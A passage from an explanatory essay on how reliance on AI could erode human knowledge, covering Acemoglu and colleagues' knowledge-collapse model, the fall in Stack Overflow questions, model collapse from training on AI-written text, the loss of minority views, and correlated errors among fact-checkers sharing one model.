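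The experiments above can't show whether recoveries are getting slower, because each tracks a single recovery at no more than two points after the AI's influence ends. Most also measure how far individuals move towards a position that researchers chose, rather than whether a population's beliefs are becoming more alike. The WildChat results don't fill this gap, since they concern the subjects people raise with a chatbot. A direct test would repeat the ten-month persuasion study every few years, on comparable topics, with both heavy and light users of AI. If the share of the effect remaining after ten months rose from 14 per cent to 30 and then to 50, people would be taking longer to return to their own views. An increase among heavy users alone would suggest that AI use contributed, although people who choose to rely on chatbots may differ in other ways.

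## The decline of independent human knowledge production

People in the persuasion experiments could drift back to views they had held before. A society that stops trusting a misleading AI system also needs knowledge to fall back on, so some of its members must have kept finding things out for themselves. But people have less reason to do this when an AI system usually gives good answers.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models where this could lead. Daron Acemoglu also co-wrote the study of AI aggregators described earlier. He and his coauthors use "knowledge collapse" to mean that a society's stock of shared knowledge falls to almost nothing, whereas Peterson uses it to mean a narrowing of the information people draw on. The working paper is purely theoretical and has not been peer reviewed.

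### Two kinds of knowledge from one effort

Someone deciding how to invest her savings needs general knowledge, such as how shares differ from government bonds and how the economy is doing. She also needs context-specific knowledge, such as how much risk she can tolerate and what other income she has, according to the Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), a plain-language summary from the authors' research centre. People usually acquire both at once.

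In the model, general and context-specific knowledge are complements, so each is worth more when a person has more of the other. Context-specific knowledge is worth nothing without general knowledge. For example, a doctor who observes every symptom can't treat the patient effectively without understanding the disease.

A person who makes an effort to learn gets a private signal about her own case and adds a little to the public signal, which is what everyone knows. For example, a programmer who tracks down a rare fault gets her own system working again. If she writes up the solution, it may help thousands of others, but she gains little from that. People in the model therefore decide how much effort to make based only on the private benefit, and shared knowledge is a by-product.

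The AI in the model gives each person a recommendation about her own case. This recommendation replaces the private signal, which was her reason for making the effort, and in the basic version of the model it adds nothing to the public signal.

Baumann and Akçay (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, reach a similar conclusion in a different way. They consider people working together who can each do their share themselves, delegate it to AI or do nothing. Using AI can be sensible for each person, yet everyone ends up worse off because the AI gets worse as its own output enters its training data.

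### How shared knowledge accumulates and decays

The stock of shared knowledge, X, is the precision of the community's best estimate of some general fact that changes over time. From one period to the next,

1/X(t+1) = 1/(X(t) + λE(t)) + Σ²

where E is everyone's total effort, λ is how much a unit of effort adds to shared knowledge, and Σ² is how much the world changes between periods. New diseases appear and banks invent new products, so old knowledge becomes less useful.

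Suppose Σ² is 1, the stock is 0.5, and people's effort adds another 0.5. The precision rises to 1, so the variance of the estimate is also 1. Change in the world then adds 1 to the variance, making it 2. This returns the precision to 0.5, so the stock is in a steady state. If everyone stopped learning, the stock would fall to 1/3, then 1/4, then 1/5.

During this decline, the community's best estimate would stay where the last evidence left it while the truth drifted away from it. The shared belief would persist because nobody was producing evidence against it. But people in the model, unlike those measuring the lake, would correctly judge that the belief was becoming less reliable.

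### How much effort people make

Each person increases her effort, e, until a little more would cost as much as it is worth to her:

B × G(X) × k × g(y + ke + τ) = e^(α − 1)

The right-hand side is the cost of a little more effort. On the left, B is what a person gains from getting her own case right when she also has the general part right, and G(X) is the chance that shared knowledge gives her the general part accurately enough. Each unit of effort adds k to the precision of what she knows about her own case, on top of the precision y she already had and the τ added by the AI's recommendation. The function g gives the extra chance of success from slightly better information, and it decreases as her information improves.

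More shared knowledge therefore encourages effort, and a more accurate AI discourages it. Since effort adds to shared knowledge, a fall in shared knowledge can lead to a further fall.

Whether that spiral ends in collapse depends on the *elasticity* of effort, the percentage by which effort changes when its return changes by 1 per cent. In the model, this elasticity equals 1/(α − 1). Acemoglu and colleagues prove that zero knowledge is a stable state only if the elasticity is above 4.

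To see where the 4 comes from, suppose the stock is already very low and falls to a quarter of its level. The effort needed to maintain it falls to a sixteenth, because at low levels the needed effort is proportional to X². The chance of getting the general part right is proportional to the square root of X, so it roughly halves, and the return to effort halves with it. With an elasticity of 3, people cut their effort to an eighth, which is more than the stock now needs, but with an elasticity of 5, they cut it to a thirty-second, and the stock keeps shrinking.

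An elasticity above 4 is a very strong response, since it means that halving the reward for learning cuts learning by more than 93 per cent. The threshold also depends on the form of the model, and would rise to 8 if doubling a person's effort raised her public contribution by only about 41 per cent.

### When removing the AI is enough

If the elasticity is below 4, the stock has one stable level above zero. A more accurate AI lowers that level, and an extremely accurate one brings it close to zero. But if the AI is removed, the stock eventually returns to its old level from any starting point above zero. Even a severe loss could therefore be soft, given enough time for the stock to recover.

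If the elasticity is above 4, the outcome depends on history. With a moderately accurate AI, the stock has a high stable state, a stable state at zero and a threshold between them. A stock above the threshold moves to the high state, and one below it falls to zero. A more accurate AI raises the threshold and lowers the high state until, at some accuracy, the two meet and disappear, leaving zero as the only steady state.

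Removing the AI makes the high state possible again, but the stock returns to it only if it is still above the threshold that holds without AI. The table shows this for an elasticity of 5 and the numbers used above, in which the stock without AI is 0.5. In this example, the AI is so accurate that people stop learning altogether, and then the AI disappears. The calculation uses the model's equations but is not in the paper, and it ignores the small effect by which a person's own effort makes further effort less valuable.

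| Periods with the AI | Stock when the AI is removed | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.143 | Returns to 0.4 in about 25 periods |
| 11 | 0.077 | Returns to 0.4, but takes more than 100 periods |
| 12 | 0.071 | Keeps falling towards zero without any AI |

The threshold without AI is about 0.073. Recovery is slow after eleven periods and does not happen after twelve, although people's chance of getting the general part right falls only from 22 to 21 per cent.

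A much weaker AI would also start the decline. In the same example, the high state disappears once AI makes a person's own effort about 5 per cent less valuable. As the AI improves towards that point, the long-run stock falls gradually from 0.5 to about 0.24. After a slight further improvement, the stock can settle only at zero.

Passing the critical level of accuracy doesn't by itself produce hard lock-in. Society can still reverse the decline by giving up the AI, as long as the stock of knowledge hasn't fallen too low to recover. Making the AI somewhat less accurate is a weaker remedy, because recovery requires a larger stock when the remaining AI is more accurate. The model doesn't specify how long a period lasts. If it is a year, the stock in the example could pass the point of no return well within thirty years, but if it is a human generation, that would take about three centuries.

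### A pause followed by a cap

Acemoglu and colleagues find that people's long-run welfare falls once AI is accurate enough, even though each person benefits from her own recommendations. They therefore consider a regulator who can add random noise to those recommendations. Under the best policy they find, the regulator first suppresses the recommendations entirely, so that people learn for themselves and rebuild the stock of knowledge. When the stock is high enough, the regulator allows AI again but permanently caps its accuracy at the level that gives the highest long-run welfare.

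The pause works only if the stock starts above the threshold that applies without AI, since below it people wouldn't learn enough even without AI. Stone Center describes the two-phase policy as necessary in general, but the paper says the pause is unnecessary if the stock starts high enough. A cap is also unnecessary if the AI's accuracy is still below the best level.

The method of judging policies favours the pause. It averages welfare over an endless future, so the losses from any pause that eventually ends do not affect the average. Those losses would matter to the people living through the pause, especially since a pause that started late would have to be long.

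In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) consider the cap politically unworkable. No developer wants to make its own product worse, a company or country that did so alone would fall behind its rivals, and accuracy is hard to define well enough to regulate. They think limits are more feasible within particular professions, several of which already restrict how their members give advice.

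### Better sharing and other sources of knowledge

Kallel and El Louadi prefer the paper's other remedy, pooling more of what people learn. In the model, this always raises welfare. It increases the stock in the high state, lowers the threshold and raises the AI accuracy a society can tolerate. But that last benefit grows slowly. When the number of people sharing knowledge is already very large, doubling the tolerable accuracy requires roughly squaring that number, for example from a thousand to a million.

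AI could improve pooling by finding and combining what people have written. But as the AI's accuracy τ rises, people's effort eventually shrinks in proportion to exp(−ετ/2), where ε is the elasticity. If better pooling multiplies the value of their contributions by less than exp(ετ/2), the stock still approaches zero as accuracy increases without limit.

The paper also considers *synthetic data*, which an AI system generates without human effort. Synthetic data can create real knowledge where a machine can check the result, as in games and formal proofs. If it adds a fixed amount of knowledge each period, zero is no longer a steady state for the knowledge stock. The stock may still settle at a low level, and a more accurate AI still lowers that level.

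A small inflow can make the decline reversible. Suppose that, in the example, the inflow each period is a thousandth of what people originally contributed per period. With a very accurate AI, the stock falls to about 0.02 instead of zero. If the AI is then removed, the stock eventually recovers fully, because there is no longer a lower level at which it can get stuck. This recovery takes hundreds of periods, so the inflow barely helps over thirty periods. With a higher elasticity, full recovery would require a larger inflow.

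People could supply the inflow too. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that everyone in the model is the same and lives for one period, so nobody produces general knowledge as a main activity. Real societies have overlapping generations. She draws on anthropologists' work on grandmothers, who use decades of experience to support their dependents, and argues that senior experts pass on knowledge in a similar way. AI that answers a novice's questions doesn't remove the experts' reason for passing on what they know.

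Her objection is mathematically sound, as the synthetic-data result confirms. A dedicated group whose effort doesn't fall with everyone else's removes the trap at zero. But the group has to keep replacing its members. If today's novices never do the work that would make them experts, the inflow that Robbins relies on will stop some decades later.

### A threshold that the equations don't produce

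Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, also claim that there is a tipping point. Their model follows people's cognitive capacity H, the quality of shared data Q and the capability of AI models M. The fixed number u, between 0 and 1, is how far people rely on AI. In slightly adapted notation,

dH/dt = a(1 − u) − buH + r₁

dQ/dt = cH − dA + r₂

dM/dt = jQ − fS + r₃

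The terms r₁, r₂ and r₃ represent outside help, such as education or data curation. A is the spread of AI-written material, and S is the resulting contamination of training data. The paper sets A = κuM and S = βA, and the remaining letters are positive constants.

Wu and colleagues write that, once u passes a critical value, the healthy state loses its stability and the system moves to a degenerate one. But with these relations the equations are linear, and for any u above zero they have a single steady state. Setting the first equation to zero gives

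H = (a(1 − u) + r₁) / (bu)

The second equation then fixes M, and the third fixes Q. This steady state is always stable. H returns to it at the rate bu. The eigenvalues that govern Q and M have a negative sum, −fβκu, and a positive product, djκu, so disturbances to Q and M also die out. Because there is only ever one steady state, the system can't switch from a healthy steady state to a degenerate one.

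The decline in this model is therefore gradual and reversible. If a and b are 1 and r₁ is 0, raising u from 0.2 to 0.8 lowers H from 4 to 0.25, and returning u to 0.2 brings H back to 4. The first equation omits M, so better models affect people's thinking only if u changes, and the paper keeps u fixed.

Wu and colleagues place the critical value where the curve of Q against u bends most sharply. A sharp bend doesn't mean that Q would recover along a different curve from the one it followed as it fell. They present the model as conceptual, and it might have a real threshold if reliance on AI grew as people's abilities declined. As it stands, the model doesn't support the claim that decline becomes irreversible.

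### The fall in public questions

Programmers on Stack Overflow publicly ask and answer one another's questions, much as the model describes. Kallel and El Louadi cite research by del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, who found that activity on the site fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They measured the drop relative to similar platforms and to regions with restricted access to ChatGPT, so a general decline in such websites doesn't easily explain it.

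The number of new questions has since fallen much further, according to the counts that KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) gives from Stack Exchange's public database.

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT's release) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The database leaves out deleted questions. Older questions have had more time to be deleted, so the real decline is probably steeper.

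ChatGPT can't have caused the whole decline, since the count had nearly halved before its release. Techzine cites hostile moderation and a policy of concentrating on a limited number of high-quality questions as causes. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?*, programmers began joining groups on Discord and Telegram around 2020, where asking was more relaxed. But if the count had kept falling at its average rate from 2014 to 2022, it would have been about 82,000 in September 2026, some 85 times the actual figure. AI assistants are the most likely reason for most of that gap.

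Acemoglu and colleagues cite Lyu and colleagues (2025), who found that people read Wikipedia less and add less to it in subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute. This suggests that people are replacing Wikipedia with ChatGPT, not merely losing interest in it. It is less clear from the Reuters Institute's click-through figures whether news sites are losing readers in the same way. Fewer visits don't directly reduce knowledge, but they leave a website with fewer people who might correct or add to it.

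### Lost knowledge and moved knowledge

Fewer new questions on Stack Overflow don't necessarily mean that less knowledge is being recorded, because many of the questions programmers no longer post would have repeated old ones. Moderators often closed such questions as duplicates. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* adds that the count leaves out reading, answers and edits, and that the site still holds about 24 million questions and 36 million answers. That archive is valuable, but in the model it is a stock that loses value as programming changes.

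The company makes a stronger version of this argument. In a reply reported by Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), its senior vice-president of community said that critics confuse a change in how people reach knowledge with the disappearance of knowledge. In the company's 2026 survey, 64 per cent of respondents said they visited less often for simple questions, and developers also reported asking more advanced ones. Advanced questions may well make up a larger share than before, but the public site receives fewer than a thousand questions of any kind in a month, so there can't be many advanced ones.

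Some of the missing discussion has presumably moved elsewhere. Kallel and El Louadi point out that programmers may be doing the same reasoning in private chats or on internal company wikis, so a count from one public website can't show how much production was lost and how much moved.

Where discussion moves affects error correction. Strangers can still read an answer and object to it on another open forum, but usually not in a conversation with an AI assistant. KIberblick describes how five colleagues may now ask the same question separately and get five slightly different answers, while a public thread would have carried a date and perhaps a comment saying that the solution no longer worked. If a programmer solves a new problem in a private chat, she has produced knowledge, but nobody else can use it to correct a shared mistake unless she or the AI's developer passes it on. The model's public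 signal therefore weakens even if she thinks as hard as before.

### Premises in dispute

The most important unknown is the elasticity of effort, which Acemoglu and colleagues do not measure. Kallel and El Louadi expect it to vary widely. Doctors and engineers have licences, reputations and legal duties that keep them learning, whereas someone fixing a spreadsheet may have no reason to learn once the AI has fixed it. Acemoglu and colleagues also note that minimum years of medical training could make effort less elastic. Collapse might therefore threaten only some fields.

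The Stack Overflow counts can't establish the elasticity of effort, meaning how strongly effort responds to its reward. Even if questions measured effort, an 85-fold fall could reflect an elasticity of 4 and a threefold drop in the value of asking, or an elasticity of 1 and an 85-fold drop. Kallel and El Louadi propose comparing teams or companies that receive AI assistants at different times, and tracking how much each contributes to public documents and forums. They acknowledge that this would show how contributions respond to AI, not the elasticity in the model. The result that depends on the number 4 concerns that elasticity, so researchers would also have to measure how much AI lowers the reward for effort.

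The premise that less effort on one task means less effort overall is weaker. Kallel and El Louadi cite studies in which customer-support workers resolved problems faster with AI and professionals wrote faster and better. Workers may spend the saved time on harder problems and publish what they find. Kallel and El Louadi say the model's central mechanism would fail if workers did this systematically. But the cited studies measured private productivity, and the public record of at least one large field so far shows no sign of compensating growth.

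People may also respond to failure differently from how the model assumes. In the model, people learn less when shared knowledge is poor, because what they learn about their own case is worth less. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations by Collins and colleagues in which people can copy from an AI system that tracks the population's average. Easy copying brings the population no lasting gain, a result known as Rogers' paradox, because copying depends on others who learn for themselves. The gain returns if people whose copied answer fails then learn the matter directly. Bad answers then lead to more learning instead of less, which works against a trap. This requires people to notice the failure, and while a programmer notices when her code crashes, an investor may not discover bad advice for twenty years.

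Kallel and El Louadi call the assumption that AI produces no general knowledge the model's most vulnerable one, citing AlphaFold's predictions of protein structures and similar systems in mathematics and weather forecasting. They also suggest that AI could help people share more, for instance by turning a programmer's one-off fix into public documentation. Their criticism applies mainly to the basic model, since the extension on synthetic data allows AI to add knowledge. But that extension keeps AI's contribution fixed however accurate AI becomes. If discoveries increase as AI improves, the stock of general knowledge could grow even while people learn less.

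AI systems could prevent a collapse of knowledge by producing it themselves, but people might still lose the ability to correct it. People can check some results without trusting the AI, such as a proof that a computer can verify or a protein structure that a laboratory can measure. But in medicine or economics, checking a claim often takes years of independent work, which people may have given up. A society could then have a large stock of knowledge and still hold a false belief because nobody could find the error independently of the AI systems.

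Kallel and El Louadi also place the model in a long history of false alarms, going back to Socrates' warning that writing would weaken memory. They accept that AI may differ from earlier tools, which mostly stored or transmitted ideas, because it can replace human reasoning. This history makes a collapse seem less likely, but it doesn't show how strongly human effort responds to AI.

In the equations of Acemoglu and colleagues' model, the AI's accuracy never changes. Its recommendations lose their value because people no longer have the general knowledge to use them. In one of their proposed tests, however, they expect recommendations to get worse as shared knowledge declines, and would count continued good quality as evidence against the model. Because consistently good AI answers are compatible with the collapse they describe, researchers would have to measure what people can still work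 out without the AI.

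## The loss of minority views when models train on AI-written text

A society can lose ideas it already has as well as fail to produce new ones. Recursive training, in which models learn partly from the output of earlier models, tends to remove rare content first. Researchers call the resulting loss of variety and accuracy *model collapse*. Radomski and colleagues searched 162 early papers on stomach ulcers and found that only four mentioned bacteria. If a language model had learned from those papers, and later models had learned from its output, the bacterial theory might not have lasted until someone needed it.

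### Why rare content goes first

Suppose 1 per cent of texts on some subject express a certain view, and a model learns from a random sample of 200. On average, two of those texts express the view, but there is about a 13 per cent chance (0.99²⁰⁰) that none do. If each model reproduces views in exactly the proportions it found, and each later model learns only from 200 texts written by the one before, a view that goes missing can't return.

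A view that survives the first sample faces the same risk in the next. After ten rounds, the 1 per cent view has about a 70 per cent chance of having disappeared, compared with well under 1 per cent for a view found in a fifth of the texts. Eventually only one view is left. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a simple model that predicts the next token, and shows that each token's chance of being the sole survivor equals its original share. The 1 per cent view would therefore have a 99 per cent chance of eventually disappearing.

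Fresh human writing keeps the loss from being permanent. If people write 20 of the 200 texts in each round, a lost view has a chance of 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent, of coming back in any given round. It may soon disappear again, and over a long run it would be missing from about 45 per cent of the samples, compared with 13 per cent if people wrote all 200 texts. Someone who consults the model at a particular moment may therefore well not find the view.

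Real models learn from far more than 200 texts. The risk depends on the expected number of texts that express the view, which is two in this example. A view found in one text in a billion would face the same risk in a sample of two billion, so chance alone threatens only extremely rare views. But models can also systematically overproduce common content, and a larger sample doesn't correct that. Suppose the view starts at 1 per cent of the training text, each model expresses it a fifth less often than its training text does, and samples are so large that chance has no effect. The table shows how common the view would then be in the training text.

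| What each new model learns from | After 9 rounds | After 99 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Only the previous model's output | 0.13 per cent | Practically zero |
| All earlier text plus an equal batch of new output each round | 0.67 per cent | 0.43 per cent |
| The previous model's output with 10 per cent fresh human text | 0.39 per cent | 0.36 per cent |

Keeping the old text slows the decline but doesn't stop it. Adding fresh human text prevents a fall below a certain floor, which the accumulating collection would drop below after about 250 rounds. Much of the dispute about model collapse is over which of these rows is closest to reality.

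### Replacing old text or adding to it

The dispute goes back to an experiment by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on text from Wikipedia. The model then continued each 64-token passage with 64 tokens of its own, and this output became the training text for the next generation. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the original model wrote more about church architecture, while the ninth generation listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When each round also included a random 10 per cent of the original text, performance fell only slightly.

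Shumailov and colleagues call the defects irreversible, which is true within a chain of models trained only on one another's output. But the researchers still had the Wikipedia articles and could have trained a new model on them at any time. Their set-up also encouraged collapse. The model was tiny by current standards, it favoured likely continuations when generating text, and in the version without original data, the researchers discarded all earlier text in each round.

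Developers usually keep their old data, so *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared replacing the data with adding to it. The researchers trained small language models on simple children's stories, had them write new ones, and trained fresh models either on the new stories alone or on the old and new together. When the new stories replaced the old, the models became steadily worse at predicting stories they hadn't seen. When the researchers kept all the stories, later models did as well as earlier ones or slightly better.

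Their mathematical explanation uses a model that fits a straight line to data. When data accumulates, the newest batch makes up about 1/*i* of the data after *i* rounds. Its random errors therefore shift the result about 1/*i* as much as the first batch's did, and add about 1/*i*² as much to the squared error. The total never exceeds about 1.65 times the first round's contribution, however many rounds follow. When each new batch replaces the earlier data, every round adds the full amount, so the total after 100 rounds is 100 times the first round's contribution.

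Enough AI-written text can sometimes substitute for the original data. If each round trains only on new output, but the amount of output grows in proportion to the round number, the same calculation gives a total of about 5.2 after 100 rounds, and the total keeps growing slowly. Xu, He and Cheng (2025) show in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* that for many kinds of model, the amount has to grow faster than this to keep the error bounded, and faster still if the training procedure is biased.

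Later work has shown that accumulation is a limited safeguard. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulation prevents collapse for sufficiently well-behaved models, but also constructs models that collapse badly despite accumulation. In *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out that training on an ever-growing collection soon takes a great deal of computing power. They also note that a complete loss of variety takes so many rounds that it rarely matters in practice. In their experiments with image generators, however, quality and diversity fell much sooner, and models that at first produced new pictures later copied pictures from their training set.

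The two sides partly disagree about what counts as collapse. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), Dohmatob and colleagues proved that even 0.1 per cent of AI-written data can halt the improvement that normally comes from a larger training set. A model could stop improving in this way without getting worse from one generation to the next. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) adds that conditions sufficient to prevent collapse may not be necessary. The error does not necessarily grow without limit even though the human-written share of an accumulating collection falls towards zero.

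Average error is the wrong measure of whether minority views survive. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained a generator of human faces on accumulating data. The later faces still differed in major respects such as gender, but glasses and other accessories no longer seemed to appear. A model could similarly lose a view held by one person in a hundred while its average error barely changed.

Experiments have not settled what percentage of fresh data is safe. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), a model trained on 10 per cent fresh data drifted further from the truth each round, while one trained on 90 per cent remained stable. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes that small fixed shares of human data are not enough and that models need more than earlier work implied. Seddik and colleagues likewise recommend using considerably less generated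 than original data. Shumailov and colleagues had a milder result with 10 per cent, but they tested one small model over a few generations and judged it by its average performance.

Collapse removes claims based on how rare they are, not how accurate they are. Some rare claims are certainly rare because they are wrong, and *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026), a paper on the danger to communities with little written text, considers the view that collapse may remove invalid information. But the same process would have removed the bacterial theory of ulcers before the acid theory.

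### Rare views that survive only in name

Even counting how often a minority view appears can mislead. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) repeatedly trained image generators on a mixture of real pictures of clothing and earlier generators' output, with bags as the rare category. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57 per cent of their original share.

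Zhang and colleagues added random variation to some of the generated images before the next round of training. This pushed some pictures of other things just inside the bag category and scattered typical bags away from its centre. The total does not show these changes because the gains at the edge made up for the losses in the middle.

Something similar might happen to the arguments in a text. Suppose a model still writes that "some economists oppose free trade", but comes to explain their opposition only with points that free traders would also accept. Counting mentions of the view would show no loss, but an opponent of free trade who read the answers would notice that her best arguments were gone. The study used pictures of clothes and artificial noise, so it can't show that this happens with language models, but it does show that a test should measure whether the model still states the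 central reasons for a minority view. Researchers would need to ask people who hold that view.

### When people stop looking beyond the centre

Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, considers people's choices instead of an AI model's training. His "knowledge collapse" includes both the narrowing of information mentioned earlier and a narrowing of what people think is available and worth knowing. His model represents the truth as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and unusual ones in the tails.

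In each round, 25 people choose between traditional research, a cheaper AI-assisted method and learning nothing. Traditional research gives a random point from anywhere on the true curve, while the AI-assisted method gives one only from within 0.75 standard deviations of the average. Public knowledge is a curve fitted to the latest 100 points, whatever their source. Each person's reward depends on how far her own point moves public knowledge towards the truth.

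These rewards work against collapse. If everyone neglects the tails, a point from the tails becomes more valuable, so people have a reason to look there. But they can judge the value of each method only from past results, and they adjust their estimates gradually. Every ten rounds, a new generation also replaces the old one and assumes that the existing range of public knowledge is all there is to know.

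After nine generations, the distance between public knowledge and the truth, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.09 when AI was no cheaper than research. It was 0.22 when AI was 20 per cent cheaper and 0.40 when AI was half price. Peterson reports these two distances as 2.3 and 3.2 times the first. The 2.3 presumably comes from unrounded figures, but the distances he gives imply a ratio of about 4.4 rather than 3.2.

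The main figure of 2.3 reflects one set of assumptions and isn't a forecast. It depends heavily on how much the AI leaves out. A limit of 0.75 standard deviations excludes about 45 per cent of a normal distribution, far more than fringe opinion. With a limit of two standard deviations, which would exclude about 5 per cent, Peterson found a minimal effect. Faster learning about the value of research also reduced the damage. The model may be too optimistic in one respect, because it rewards anyone who brings public knowledge closer to the truth. In reality, someone who revives a correct but unpopular idea may wait decades for recognition, as the Greek doctor who treated ulcers with antibiotics did.

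Whether the loss can be reversed depends mostly on generational change. Without it, minority views become rarer, but the loss doesn't keep growing. When each generation inherits a narrower range of views, even people who do traditional research search only within that range. Raising the price of AI again would therefore not be enough to recover what an earlier generation had forgotten, because someone would also have to look outside the range they inherited.

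### Several models instead of one

If one model stops producing a view, another might still produce it. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, compared groups of 1, 2, 4 and 16 small language models. They divided the same Wikipedia text equally among the models in each group, so each model in a group of 16 received a sixteenth of it. After each round of writing, they pooled the group's output, shuffled it and divided it again for the next round of training.

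The single model did best at first, because it had the most data, but it deteriorated quickly. Across all ten rounds, groups of four models did best. The group of 16 started badly but improved, and across 20 rounds the best number of models was higher than four. When Hodel and West used larger models and more text, the single model collapsed more severely and the advantage of having several models grew. The advantage also remained when they replaced 10 per cent of the generated text with original text in each round.

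The experiment measured how well the models predicted ordinary Wikipedia text and did not test whether they retained minority views. The models also differed only in which random part of the same collection each was trained on. A village that trained a model on its own records would preserve something more specific than a random sample, as with the local aggregators described earlier.

The number of AI products on the market doesn't show how many independent models there are. The 25 models that gave very similar answers to open-ended requests came from many developers, but they would have protected minority views much less than 25 models with different sources.

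### Losing the answer, the text or the skill

A minority view may disappear from what models write, from the written record, or from what living people know how to do. These three kinds of loss are easy to confuse, but some are much easier to undo than others.

Loss from a model's output is the easiest to reverse. Sometimes a user only has to word the request differently, as the experiments with metaphors about time showed. If the view is missing from the model itself, developers can train another model if they still have texts that express the view. This may be expensive, and somebody has to notice the gap, but under the working definition the loss is soft as long as a developer is among those who may act to reverse it.

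When the last copy of a text is destroyed, as with the burnt book described earlier, the loss is hard, and a language model can't reverse it. Peterson mentions Basilides, an early Christian author whom we know only through writings that denounce and sometimes misrepresent him. A model could write a fluent defence of Basilides in his own style, but it would be a guess based on what his enemies wrote. Most texts are more likely to be neglected than destroyed. Peterson counts information as lost for practical purposes if it sits in an archive and everybody thinks looking for it is too costly or not worthwhile. That loss is soft, since one curious reader may be enough to reverse it.

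Practical knowledge can disappear while descriptions of it survive. Peterson's examples include Roman concrete, whose recipe was lost and whose durability people still can't fully explain, and hunter-gatherers' ability to identify thousands of plants and their medical uses. A written list of those plants would help someone relearn them, but she would have to work out from the page what a teacher could have shown her in the forest. People can often recover part of such knowledge, but this takes decades and considerable resources, and the revived version may differ from the original.

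If a model loses a minority view or knowledge of a craft before people do, those people can write new texts that developers can use to repair the model. A model that has lost the view can't restore lost texts, and texts alone may not restore a skill that people have stopped practising. Minority groups that still argue their case in public therefore do more to keep their views recoverable than their share of the training data would suggest.

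### Archives, filters and records of origin

How urgent this is depends on how much new writing comes from AI and what developers do with it. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) cites evidence that AI-written material has entered the web, benchmarks for testing models, and even annotations that developers pay people to make. It doesn't estimate the share of new web text that is AI-written.

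AI developers' practice is not much clearer. They deliberately train on synthetic data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues note that the training sets of Meta's Llama models grew from 1.4 trillion tokens to 2 trillion and then 15 trillion, and presume that both human and AI-written text accumulated in them. But the totals don't show how much of each there was, or whether Meta kept all the old text. Because few developers publish their training data, outsiders can't tell which row of the earlier table a given model belongs in.

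The simplest safeguard is to keep text from before language models became common and include it in every later training run. Shumailov and colleagues argue that companies that collected such text early have an advantage. In the example of the 200 texts, permanently keeping the original sample would stop any view in it from disappearing completely. It would not preserve views the sample missed, and it would become outdated. An archive closed in 1954 would have kept the four papers that mentioned bacteria, but not the evidence from the 1980s that persuaded doctors. Developers would still need new human work, and people may be producing less of it.

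Developers might filter out AI-written text to find that new work. *SynthSentry* (2026), which proposes a detector for training data, notes that earlier studies of collapse offered no way to tell whether an unlabelled collection was contaminated.

Even a fairly accurate filter for AI-written text can reduce the share of minority views in training data. Suppose half of new texts come from AI, and the filter removes 90 per cent of those and 5 per cent of human texts. AI text then falls to about 10 per cent of the collection. But if the filter removes 30 per cent of the human texts that express an unusual view, perhaps because their authors write in an unusual way, that view's share of the remaining human writing falls by about a quarter.

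In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem, in which filters select good AI-generated data and discard the rest. They considered institutions, such as hospitals, that can compare generated records only with their own. A hospital with few elderly patients may reject accurate records of elderly people because they don't resemble its existing records. In the mathematical model, such selection eventually eliminates variety even if the institutions keep all the earlier data. The researchers reduced the damage by letting several institutions build a shared standard of comparison without exchanging raw records. For minority views, the equivalent would be to let people who hold them help decide what a filter keeps.

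Provenance records, which document where a text came from, would reduce the guesswork in filtering. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that organisations building and deploying models share this information, but say it is unclear how to track AI-written content at scale. The records would also have to cover more than who typed the words. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a journalist who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes the article herself. A detector would correctly classify her article as human writing, but the next model would still learn ChatGPT's list of films from it.

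## When the institutions that check claims rely on the same models

If a journalist copies ChatGPT's list of the best films, an editor may notice a mistake in it, unless the editor checks the list with ChatGPT. Societies have fact-checkers, scientific journals and regulators partly so that one can catch what another overlooks. This doesn't work if they have *correlated errors*, meaning that they tend to be wrong about the same cases.

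### What a shared model does to the odds

Suppose five checkers each miss 10 per cent of false claims. If their misses are independent, the probability that all five miss the same false claim is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. Now suppose they all use the same AI model, and half of each checker's misses are claims that the model wrongly passes. All five checkers then miss those claims, which make up 5 per cent of all false claims. False claims get past all five about 5,000 times as often as before, even though each checker still misses only 10 per cent. Adding more checkers that use the same model couldn't bring the share of false claims that everyone misses below 5 per cent.

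A standard formula expresses the loss as an effective number of independent checkers:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

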